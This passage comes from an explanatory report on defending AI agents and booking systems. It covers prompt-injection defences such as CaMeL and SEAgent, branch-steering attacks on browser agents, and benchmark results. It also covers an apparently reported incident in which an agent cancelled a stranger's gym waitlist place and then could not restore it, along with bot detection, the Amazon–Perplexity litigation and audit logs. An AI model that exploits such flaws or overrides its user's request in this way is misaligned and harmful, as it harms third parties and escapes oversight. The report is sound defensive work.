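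More specific rules would help, and SEAgent can also check a call's arguments, so a developer could allow new events only if every guest has a company address. That would stop an outsider who must be a guest to see the event, but not one who can already see Dana's calendar. The original rule would also allow Owen's meeting if the agent found the free hour using only busy times, because a tool that returns only times could have the "trusted" label.

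SEAgent also handles instructions that take effect only on a later request, like those that made Gemini act when the user typed "thanks". It clears the agent's context and the graph after each request. If the agent later needs something from an earlier exchange, SEAgent restores the relevant entry with its links, so the rules still apply to it.

Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when outside content prompts them to. Under their rules, an agent that had read only busy times from a trusted source could still cancel Dana's supplier call on its own initiative. The framework defends against manipulation by outside content, but gives much less protection against the agents that worked around an obstacle.

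The researchers used API-Bank, a separate set of tool-using tasks, to test how often the rules interfere with legitimate work. They found two false alarms, both in tasks that used three or more tools, a rate of 5.13% for that group. In each case, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit most of its articles, so this could again let hidden instructions through.

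### Planning before reading the invitation

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, avoids the problem of Owen's meeting by fixing the plan before any outside text arrives. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its division of work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model processes outside text when the program needs it, but has no access to tools. For Dana's request, a simplified program might be:

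```
events = read_events("Thursday")
busy = read_busy_times("Owen", "Thursday")
slot = first_free_hour(events, busy)
create_event(slot, guests=["Owen"])
```

A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. The outsider's text arrives in the variable `events`, but the privileged model has already finished writing the program and never receives it. No line of the program copies meeting titles into a new event, so the hidden instructions have no effect, and Owen still gets his invitation. The outsider retains a little influence, because the program will avoid the hour his event occupies on Thursday.

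Even when the plan is fixed, an outsider can alter the values that pass through it. Suppose Dana asks the agent to send a summary of her Thursday to everyone on the latest invitation. The program has to take the guest list from the invitation, where the outsider can put his own address. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each call, the interpreter passes this record to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. A policy could block any call that would send Dana's meetings to someone who isn't a permitted reader.

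Reports differ on how well this works. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL prevented unauthorised transfers when an attacker altered a recipient's address, but Ji and colleagues bypassed it in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let in his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message, and the attacker added a different ID to that message. The program followed the owner's request but opened the door to the wrong person. A policy of rejecting every ID taken from a message would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's legitimate request. Prompting the owner with the name registered to that ID might have helped more.

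The design also struggles when the choice of action depends on the content. If Dana writes "deal with my new invitations", the privileged model has to decide what to do with invitations it isn't allowed to read. It can write branches in advance, such as accepting a meeting if the hour is free, but it can't add a step nobody anticipated. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this need to plan in advance. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible because it chooses one action at a time while hiding outside text from the planner. Its developers report a modest drop in completed tasks.

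#### Several agents

Protecting each agent separately may fail when one passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database and one to send messages. They asked the agents to post a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email.

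The poisoned calendar title that passed from Gemini's calendar agent to its coordinator exploited a similar weakness. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and its content. The receiving agent's planner receives the instruction, such as "send the provided content to Julie", but not the content. The interpreter blocks any request whose instruction includes data from a tool.

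#### Agents that use a browser

A browser agent is harder to protect because it normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes a plan for everything the agent might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for an agent that uses connectors. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, agents with this protection kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

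An attacker can still mislead the part of the agent that looks at the screen. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. A false "Confirm your booking" button might work the same way. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker picks among steps already in the plan.

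*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a system, COBRA, that checks the requests a browser sends to a website. With an approved map of the site's operations, it can distinguish between operations on the same site. It remains an open question how such a system could judge the meaning of free text, such as the notes in a calendar event.

### Results on AgentDojo

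Researchers often compare these defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. Forty of the tasks are set in the office, which includes email, files and a calendar. In one task, the agent must count the user's appointments on a given day and summarise their descriptions.

The benchmark places an attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read, and pairs every task in a setting with every attack goal for that setting. In the original version, the office setting has 40 tasks and six attack goals, which make up 240 of the 629 test cases. A program then inspects the simulated calendar, inbox and accounts to see what changed. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the attack might fool the judge too.

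AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first figure matters because an agent that refused everything would stop every attack but complete no tasks. *CT0* (October 2026) reported that a filter based on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed under attack from 42 to 18 out of 64.

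The next table gives figures for older defences on the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed the figures in November 2026 from AgentDojo's published logs, using 76 of the tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
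| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. If Dana only wants to know what is on her calendar, the agent keeps the tool for reading events but not the one for creating them. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Booking Dana's meeting with Owen would be such a case, because both the booking and the outsider's attack require the agent to create an event.

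SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.14% to zero across AgentDojo, and from 26.46% to zero in the office setting. These figures depend on the labels, which a language model assigned and people corrected. To measure completed tasks, Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, where an agent without the memory component did about as well as an unprotected one. With the memory component, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

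Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer results for CaMeL in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, including one for the calendar, and ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
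| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Agents completed fewer tasks with the protection. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point.

GPT-5.5's score of zero in the table applies only to a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers warn against taking it as general resistance. The table therefore does not show that CaMeL reduces task completion for no benefit on this model. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows the limits of a fixed set by generating new attacks. DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted more than 90% of the standard attacks without any defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced their success to zero, but also cut completed tasks from 89.5%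 to 54.4%. Even with the filter, the new attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more often than the standard attacks had without it.

*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to the agent. In the banking tasks, new attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the action open and 13.9% of the time when it specified everything. For a calendar, "deal with my new invitations" would be an open request, and "book Owen for Thursday at two" would be a fully specified one.

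## Protecting the booking system itself

In 2026 an AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to help its user, an Australian named Andrew. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses and was trying out OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude. Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, first reported the incident on August 10, and Engadget retold it in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

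Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes how Andrew asked an AI agent for a place in a popular morning class. The agent reported that it had booked him in months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow. He was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, called this a test, and told Andrew, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." When he asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't. He then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

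This account relies on Andrew and the messages his agent sent him. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that the supplier told ABC it does not discuss specific security matters, while Engadget reports that the developer did not respond. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice about the case the next day, but attributed the facts to ABC. Some retellings also differ. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says the agent took first place for Andrew, but the agent's own message put him third, which is where he would be if one person ahead of him were removed.

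The gym could expect little help from the criminal law. IBTimes UK explains that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked for a place in a class. No one has reported any charges.

If the agent's description is right, the booking software wrongly accepted a date outside the gym's limit and a cancellation from someone who did not own the booking.

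### Checking whose booking it is

Object-level authorisation is a server's check that the requester may act on this particular record. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the gym's software checked whether a customer could make a reservation or join a waiting list, but never whether the booking they cancelled was theirs. In simplified code, a cancellation without that check might look like this:

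```
cancel(request):
    member = logged_in_member(request)
    booking = find_booking(request.booking_id)
    delete(booking)
```

The server finds out who is asking and then makes no use of the answer. Any member can cancel any booking by putting its number in the request. A safer version compares the two:

```
cancel(request):
    member = logged_in_member(request)
    booking = find_booking(request.booking_id)
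    if booking is missing or booking.owner != member:
        return "Booking not found"
    mark_as_cancelled(booking)
    notify(booking.owner)
```

The server has to take the member's identity from the login session. If it used a field in the request instead, an agent could fill in another member's name. The server also gives the same answer whether a booking doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so nobody can use the replies to work out which booking numbers are real.

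Every operation that accepts a booking number needs this check, including the one that only displays a booking. Dana's agent could see Owen's hospital appointment because the check was missing when it asked to read the booking.

A flaw like this can survive for years because customers rarely run into it. The website shows members a cancel button only beside their own bookings. But the button just sends the server a message containing the booking number, and any program can send the same message with a different number. An agent that reads the page's code or calls the server directly may find the flaw while looking for a way to finish its task. Long random booking numbers are harder to guess, but the server still needs to check that the booking belongs to the member, because it may reveal the numbers elsewhere, such as in the data behind a waiting list.

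Real systems need a more complicated rule than "owner equals member", because a receptionist cancels bookings for everyone and a daughter may manage her father's clinic appointments. The server can keep a list of who may act for whom and check it on each request. Staff accounts then become the weak point, because an agent connected to the receptionist's account would pass the check for every patient. The clinic could give that agent a separate account that can view the day's appointments but cannot cancel them.

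The ownership check works the same way for a person, a script or an agent, so the gym would not have needed to know that Andrew was using an agent. It does not protect a customer whose own agent cancels the wrong appointment, because the owner and the requester match.

### Limits, undo and notice

Andrew's early booking was in his own name, so an ownership check would have let it through. IBTimes UK reports that the website showed members the gym's limits but the booking system behind it did not enforce them. The server itself has to check the requested date against the limit, using its own clock, because a web page calendar that offers only the next seven days helps customers choose a date but can be bypassed.

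The same goes for limits on quantity. *Restaurant reservation fraud*, a guide from the restaurant booking service Resy, mentions businesses that cap the number of reservations an account can make in a week. Such a cap can fail if the server counts the account's existing reservations first and saves the new one later. Suppose a customer has one booking left and their agent sends two requests at the same moment. If the server checks the count for both requests before saving either booking, it accepts both. A person clicking through a website seldom triggers this, but an agent can easily send several requests at once. The server should count and save in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

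A booking system can also make cancellations easier to undo. Andrew's agent told him that the person it had removed would have to rejoin the waiting list, which meant going to the back, behind Andrew. If the server had kept the record and marked it as cancelled, the gym could have restored it with the original joining time and returned the person to the top.

This is harder with a place in a class or a slot at a clinic, because the server may offer it to the next customer within seconds. The system could hold it for a while before releasing it. A clinic might hold a slot for an hour if the appointment is a week away, but release it at once if the appointment is that afternoon, because an hour's delay could leave the slot empty.

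A hold helps only if the owner learns of the cancellation in time. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone told the gym member why the booking had disappeared. The server should send the owner a notice with a link for restoring the booking. It should use the contact details it held before the request, in case the intruder has just changed them. In the gym case, the notice would have gone to someone whose messages the agent could not read. If an agent cancels its own user's appointment, it may be able to read an emailed notice, as it can login codes, so a text message to the user's phone would be safer.

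### Two hundred requests an hour

In September 2026, a venture investor found that Resy had deactivated his account. He had asked Instinct, the assistant from the Luma case, to get him a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan restaurant where reservations are scarce. Fingerprint, which sells bot-detection software, quotes CNN as reporting that the agent had been contacting Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day". The Israeli news site ynet reports about 200 requests an hour, with a check every 0.4 seconds when new tables became available.

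The investor discovered the block when he tried to book another meal. Resy later restored his account but said it does not allow outside bots. Because Resy responded, this case is better confirmed than the gym case, which relies almost entirely on what the user said.

Booking services commonly defend themselves with rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time. The simplest kind counts requests per hour. Another gives each account a bucket of permits. Each request uses one, and the server adds new permits at a fixed pace until the bucket is full. The table applies an example of each kind to four patterns of use.

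| Pattern | Limit of 300 requests an hour | Bucket of 20, with one new permit every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One account sends 200 requests an hour, evenly spaced | Never stops it | Never stops it |
| One account sends a request every 0.4 seconds | Stops it after two minutes | Stops it after about eight seconds |
| 1,000 accounts each send one request a minute | Never stops them | Never stops them |
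| One account cancels one stranger's booking | Never stops it | Never stops it |

The bucket is much better at stopping a burst than a steady search, because 20 quick requests empty it. To catch the steady search, the service would also need a daily limit. At 200 requests an hour, an agent sends 4,800 a day, far more than a person looking for a dinner reservation would send.

No per-account limit can deal with the thousand accounts in the third row. Each account sends requests at a reasonable rate, but together they send about 17 a second. The accounts may belong to one reseller, or to a thousand customers whose agents are all trying to book the same table. Instinct alone reportedly passed 100,000 users in September. A limit on total requests protects the server but also slows down people using the website by hand.

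A rate limit would not have prevented the gym case in the last row. Rate limits only restrict the number of requests, and one request was enough to remove the person at the top of the list.

A service must also decide what to do with an account that reaches the limit. Deactivating it punishes the customer for something they may not know about, as the investor's experience suggests. A milder response is to refuse further requests for a few minutes and state when the agent may try again. A well-behaved agent can then wait until that time, though one that treats the refusal as an obstacle may look for another way in.

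Resy's first-come, first-served releases also reward speed, which is presumably why the agent checked so often. A restaurant could instead accept requests for ten minutes and then draw lots, with one entry per account. An agent that checked every 0.4 seconds would have no advantage over a person who checked once, although a reseller with 50 accounts would still have an advantage over a person with one.

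### Telling an agent from a person

A service has to recognise agents before it can ban them or set different limits for them. Booking sites faced this problem with earlier, simpler bots. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Resy used two-factor authentication and boxes that users tick to show they are human, and that its competitor Tock had added similar boxes.

These tests are weaker against an agent that operates a real browser for a real customer, because the agent can click a box and enter a login code. According to Fingerprint, Instinct texts its user for the code and then types it into the website.

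#### Signed requests

An agent can instead declare what it is. The crudest way is to put a name in the request, but any program can copy a name. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing web requests, makes the declaration much harder to forge:

1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It publishes one at a web address and keeps the other private.
2. The agent attaches a signature to each request, which it makes with the private key. The signature covers details such as the website's name and an expiry time.
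3. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website applies whatever rule it has set for that company's agents.

The expiry time and the website's name stop an eavesdropper from reusing the signature later or on another site. But a valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the company's key, not that the customer asked for this booking or that the agent understood the request. Andrew's agent could have signed its cancellation and still removed the stranger, so the ownership check is still needed.

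Signing is also voluntary, and an agent that expects a site to turn it away has a reason not to sign. Fingerprint reports that Instinct does not use Web Bot Auth and presents itself to websites as a person. A site can use valid signatures to help it admit agents it trusts, but it can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is an agent or a person.

#### Behavioural signals

To detect agents that don't declare themselves, a site has to rely on indirect signs, such as the time between clicks, pointer movements, unusual browser features, and a network address that belongs to a data centre. Software combines these signs to estimate whether a visitor is an agent.

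Fingerprint announced a label that identifies the AI agent Instinct to websites using Fingerprint's product. The label includes a verdict of "bad", the agent's name and a confidence level of low, medium or high. Fingerprint says that "bad" means only that Instinct doesn't declare its identity, and says that most of the agent's users are real customers running errands. The company has a commercial interest in persuading websites that they need such a label, and its announcement gives no error rates.

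A detector can miss an agent that waits between clicks and varies its timing, and it can flag a person who navigates by keyboard, uses a screen reader or connects through a company network. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that a detector flags. For a site that wants to separate agents from people, that is the share of human visits labelled as agents.

When agents are rare, many flagged visitors can be human even if the detector has a low false positive rate. Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits, 200 of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 180 agents and 98 people, so more than a third of the flagged visitors are human. If 2,000 of the visits came from agents, the same detector would flag 1,800 agents and 80 people, and about 4% of those flagged would be human. A site that automatically closed flagged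 accounts would harm a similar number of people in both cases, but would stop far fewer agents in the first.

Some restaurants have tried to keep AI agents out by taking bookings over the telephone. The Russian-language news site The Insider, citing a Guardian report from November 2026, describes this as a growing practice among British restaurateurs. It doesn't stop agents entirely. Dave Strauss, a co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, recently took a call from a bot with an almost human voice, which identified itself as an AI when he asked.

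### Blocking a customer's agent or letting it in

A restaurant that blocks undeclared agents may turn away paying customers, but if it admits these agents, it accepts software that holds passwords and payment details and may make bad bookings. Restaurateurs told ynet about automated reservations that customers later cancelled, and about tables booked for five when only two people arrived.

Resy reports that bots and brokers fail to turn up for reservations four times as often as the general population. This supports strict rules against people who book tables to resell them. It is weaker evidence for restricting personal AI assistants, because the figure groups bots and brokers together, and someone who asks an agent to book dinner may be as likely to turn up as anyone else.

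How much a business loses by blocking agents depends largely on demand. A restaurant like 4 Charles loses almost nothing by turning an agent away because it will fill the table anyway, while a no-show deprives another customer of a seat. At a half-empty restaurant, a no-show does less harm because nobody else wanted the table, but blocking an agent may mean a lost sale. A clinic has a further reason to be cautious about blocking agents, since a patient who relies on one because of a disability may find it hard to book any other way.

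The service can handle different requests differently. Fingerprint suggests slowing agents to human speed where places are limited, asking for more proof of identity when an unidentified agent tries to change account settings, and letting routine purchases through. This is sensible advice even for a site that buys no detection product. Many of these rules could apply to everyone. For example, a clinic could ask for confirmation before any change of phone number, so it wouldn't need to decide whether the visitor was a person.

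A booking service can also offer agents an official route. Resy bars outside bots but has added bookings to ChatGPT, and Claude users can install a Resy connector from Anthropic's *Resy* page. Through a connector, the service can limit agents to finding and booking tables and identify which company's product is connecting.

Companies have set very different terms for AI agents. Delta does not let them book flights, and Yelp admits them only under a paid data licence, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which relays a report by The Verge. The Insider reports that easyJet has an arrangement with Meta that makes the airline's site and app easier for Muse to use. A site's general bot protection may also block agents that the site has no rule against, so a company that wants agents as customers has to check that its defences let them in.

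Official routes favour agents from large companies. A gym's software supplier may sign an agreement with OpenAI or Meta, but it is unlikely to negotiate with everyone who runs OpenClaw at home. If those users' agents can book classes only by posing as people, they will probably do so. An open system for signed requests would let small developers identify themselves, provided that sites didn't block every unfamiliar name.

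The rules for booking agents also vary by place. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book sought-after restaurant tables, but in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, Jackson (2026) questions whether the newer AI apps comply.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Resy could deactivate the investor's account under its own terms of service. It is less clear whether a platform can treat the company behind an agent as an intruder when the customer has given permission. The leading US dispute over this is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that logs into customers' Amazon accounts, compares products and places orders. The case concerns shopping, but a restaurant or an airline that bans agents faces the same question.

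Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It could cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in favour of Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the ruling let platforms revoke an outside company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords, so access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised.

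Amazon alleged that Perplexity had continued after several such letters, and that Comet's requests resembled ordinary browsing. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* reports that Amazon also alleged Comet made customers' data less secure by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers. More broadly, Amazon holds that companies buying on a customer's behalf should do so openly and respect the decision of the business they buy from.

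Perplexity answered that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because fewer people would see its adverts if agents did the shopping. Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity on appeal, in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined.

District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected accounts. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal. On August 4, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel overturned it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

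The panel's reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the user's own browser communicates with Amazon, while the agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The panel concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It regarded the agent as a tool, and was also concerned that a broader reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

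The decision gives agents no general right to enter a website that forbids them. The panel limited it to the evidence before it and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, as The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports. Companies may also still be able to sue for breach of contract. A booking service can therefore still forbid agents in its terms, block them technically and close the accounts of customers who use them.

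The panel's reasoning may not apply to every agent. Fingerprint describes Instinct as running on a cloud computer with its own browser. If so, a machine provided by the agent's company contacts the booking site directly. The panel found that Perplexity's servers did not do this. A court could still decide that the customer is using the site, but the August ruling doesn't settle that question.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

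*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a November 20 hearing that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. Such a claim might avoid the argument that only the customer accessed Amazon's computers. On December 1 she narrowed the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon to pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

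## Audit logs and attribution

The Ninth Circuit had to decide whether Perplexity or its customer had accessed Amazon's computers, and it relied on evidence about which machine had contacted which. A company that finds a meeting missing from its calendar has a similar problem on a smaller scale: it must work out who removed the meeting, usually with only an audit log as evidence.

If Dana's weekly supplier call disappears from her calendar, she may have deleted it, or her agent may have cancelled it to make room for a meeting with Owen. An outsider may also have manipulated the agent into deleting it, or someone may have deleted it using her stolen token. A poor log records all four cases as "dana@example.com deleted event 3318".

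### One entry for Dana's booking

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, sets out what an audit record should establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. Recording identity takes several fields when an agent is involved, because the person, agent, application and token can each vary separately. An investigator also needs to know what the user asked for.

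Dana asked for her meeting with Owen on Monday, October 12. A useful entry for the booking might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-12, 09:14:07 UTC | When did it happen? |
| Person | dana@example.com | Whose access did the agent use? |
| Agent | dana-scheduler-01 | Which agent acted? |
| Application | Example Assistant, client 7f20 | Whose software sent the call? |
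| Token | Token ID 8c41; busy times and owned events | Which grant allowed it, and what else did that grant permit? |
| Operation | Create event | What did the agent try to do? |
| Event | ID 5203; Thursday 14:00–15:00; guest owen@example.com | Which record did it affect, and how? |
| Request | Request 302, typed by Dana at 09:13:41 | What prompted it? |
| Result | Allowed by policy; event created | Did it take effect? |

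The log entry records an identifier for the token instead of the token itself, because otherwise anyone who could read the log could use the token.

The request field is the most useful for telling apart the four explanations for the missing supplier call. If the deletion also belongs to request 302, an investigator can read Dana's request and see that she asked the agent to book a meeting and said nothing about cancelling one. If Dana deleted the call herself, the agent field should be empty. If a thief deleted it, the entry would have no matching request and might show an unfamiliar application.

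An attack through an invitation is harder to recognise because its log entry can look the same as one left by an agent overstepping on its own. Earlier entries for the same request would show that the agent had just read an event from an outsider, but only if the log records reads as well as changes.

An agent may act without a request, either because it runs on a schedule or because its provider started it without the user. The request field then needs a value such as "none; started by the provider's server at 07:46", because a blank would look the same as a logging fault.

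The log should record refused actions too. If Dana's agent tried and failed 40 times to open Owen's private events, a log of only successful actions would omit every attempt. The result field should give the reason for each refusal, since "no permission" and "no approval within three minutes" point to different problems.

No single system has all nine fields. The calendar server receives the token and the operation, but Dana's request stays with the agent's software. That software can attach the request's number to every call, and the calendar server can copy the number into its log. Without the number, an investigator has to match the two logs by time, which becomes guesswork when an agent works on several requests at once. The number is less trustworthy than the rest of the server's log entry because it comes from the software under investigation.

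### What Google and Microsoft record

Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both keep logs that an organisation's administrators can search. The table describes them as of 2025.

| Activity | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to events | Creation, deletion, new times and titles, guests and their replies | Updates and deletions by default; creation by the calendar's owner only if an administrator adds it |
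| Reading events | No entry in the calendar log | Requests through Microsoft Graph, if the organisation has switched on a separate log |
| Access grants to applications | User, application and scopes | User, application and permissions |
| Usual retention | Six months | 180 days, or a year for many records with a premium licence |

When an application changes an event, Google's calendar log attributes the change to the user whose access the application used. The log also records which interface the request came through, such as the website or the programming interface that connectors use. If Dana's supplier call was deleted through the programming interface, an investigator would check the log of OAuth grants to find which applications could edit her events at the time. If only one could, it would be the one responsible, but if there were several, the investigator would have to look at the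 calls each application made, which the OAuth log can also record.

Microsoft's mailbox audit log also covers calendars, but by default it may not record events that an owner creates. An agent with delegated access to Dana's calendar would normally count as the calendar's owner. The log would therefore have an entry if the agent cancelled the supplier call, but might have none for the meeting it booked with Owen. An outsider's event full of copied meeting titles could go unrecorded for the same reason. An administrator can fix this by adding the "Create" action for owners.

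Microsoft Graph, the interface that most connectors to Microsoft 365 use, has an activity log that covers reads. Each entry includes the application, the user, the address requested and a status code, but not the data returned. The status codes mean the log also shows failed requests. The organisation has to arrange storage for the log, and can't recover activity from before it did so.

Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, produces a different kind of audit record, which lists the user, the time, the program in which they used Copilot, and references to files and other items that Copilot drew on. It can also flag a suspected prompt injection. The record doesn't include the text of the conversation, which Microsoft stores in the user's mailbox. Compliance staff can search for it there with a separate tool, so finding out what Dana asked Copilot may require different permissions from finding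 out what it opened.

Audit logs can lack entries that their documentation says they will contain. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that the audit log omitted the usual reference to a file when a user asked Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. He said Microsoft fixed the fault after he reported it. An employee could have used the fault deliberately to read files unnoticed, or triggered it by accident.

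An agent's access can last longer than the record of who approved it. If a user connects an agent in March and it misbehaves in November, a log that keeps entries for six months will no longer contain the approval. An organisation can avoid this by exporting the logs to its own storage. People with personal accounts have no administrator's log, though they can see which applications are connected.

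Both companies revise what they record, and settings differ between organisations. An administrator can find out what a particular set-up logs by having the agent read, create, change and delete a test event, then checking a few hours later which of the four actions appear in the log.

### When the agent looks like its user

When an agent uses a connector, the Google and Microsoft logs can at least identify the application. If the agent works in the user's logged-in browser instead, the server has no information to record in the agent field.

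McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, describes how easily an agent can end up working under a person's name. While testing Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), he connected it to Freshdesk, a customer-support service, by signing in through his browser with his work account. The bot then checked for new support tickets every fifteen minutes, or 96 times a day. If Freshdesk's log records only the account name, the bot's checks, including those made overnight, will appear under McAteer's name.

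This can harm the user in a dispute. If the agent deletes a client's appointment, the log may support an accusation against Dana, who has no way to show that she was at lunch. The confusion also lets a person who deliberately deleted the appointment blame the agent.

#### A separate identity for the agent

The simplest way to distinguish an agent's changes from its user's is to give the agent its own account. If Dana shares her work calendar with `dana-scheduler-01`, the log attributes the agent's changes to that account, and her employer can suspend the account without locking her out. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, first released as a preview in May 2025, lets an organisation register agents in its directory.

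An agent's separate account still needs a named owner. If 30 employees share one scheduling agent, the account name identifies the agent but not the colleague who asked it to cancel a meeting. Many booking sites don't offer separate accounts for agents. A gym member who wanted one would probably have to buy a second membership.

#### Tokens that name both

A token can name Dana and the agent together. The IETF published a standard way to do this in 2020, RFC 8693, for software that calls one service on behalf of a user of another. Applied to Dana's agent, it would work like this:

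1. Dana signs in, and the agent's software obtains a token that represents her.
2. The agent has a token of its own, which represents the agent.
3. The software sends both to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for the calendar.
4. The server checks that this agent may act for Dana and issues a new token that names them both.
5. The agent presents the new token to the calendar server, which copies both names into its log.

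In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "dana-scheduler-01" },
  "scope": "calendar.freebusy calendar.events.owned"
}
```

The first two lines identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. `sub` (subject) is the person whose access the agent uses, and `act` (actor) is the party using that access. RFC 8693 calls this delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, in which the token names only Dana and the calendar server cannot distinguish the agent from her.

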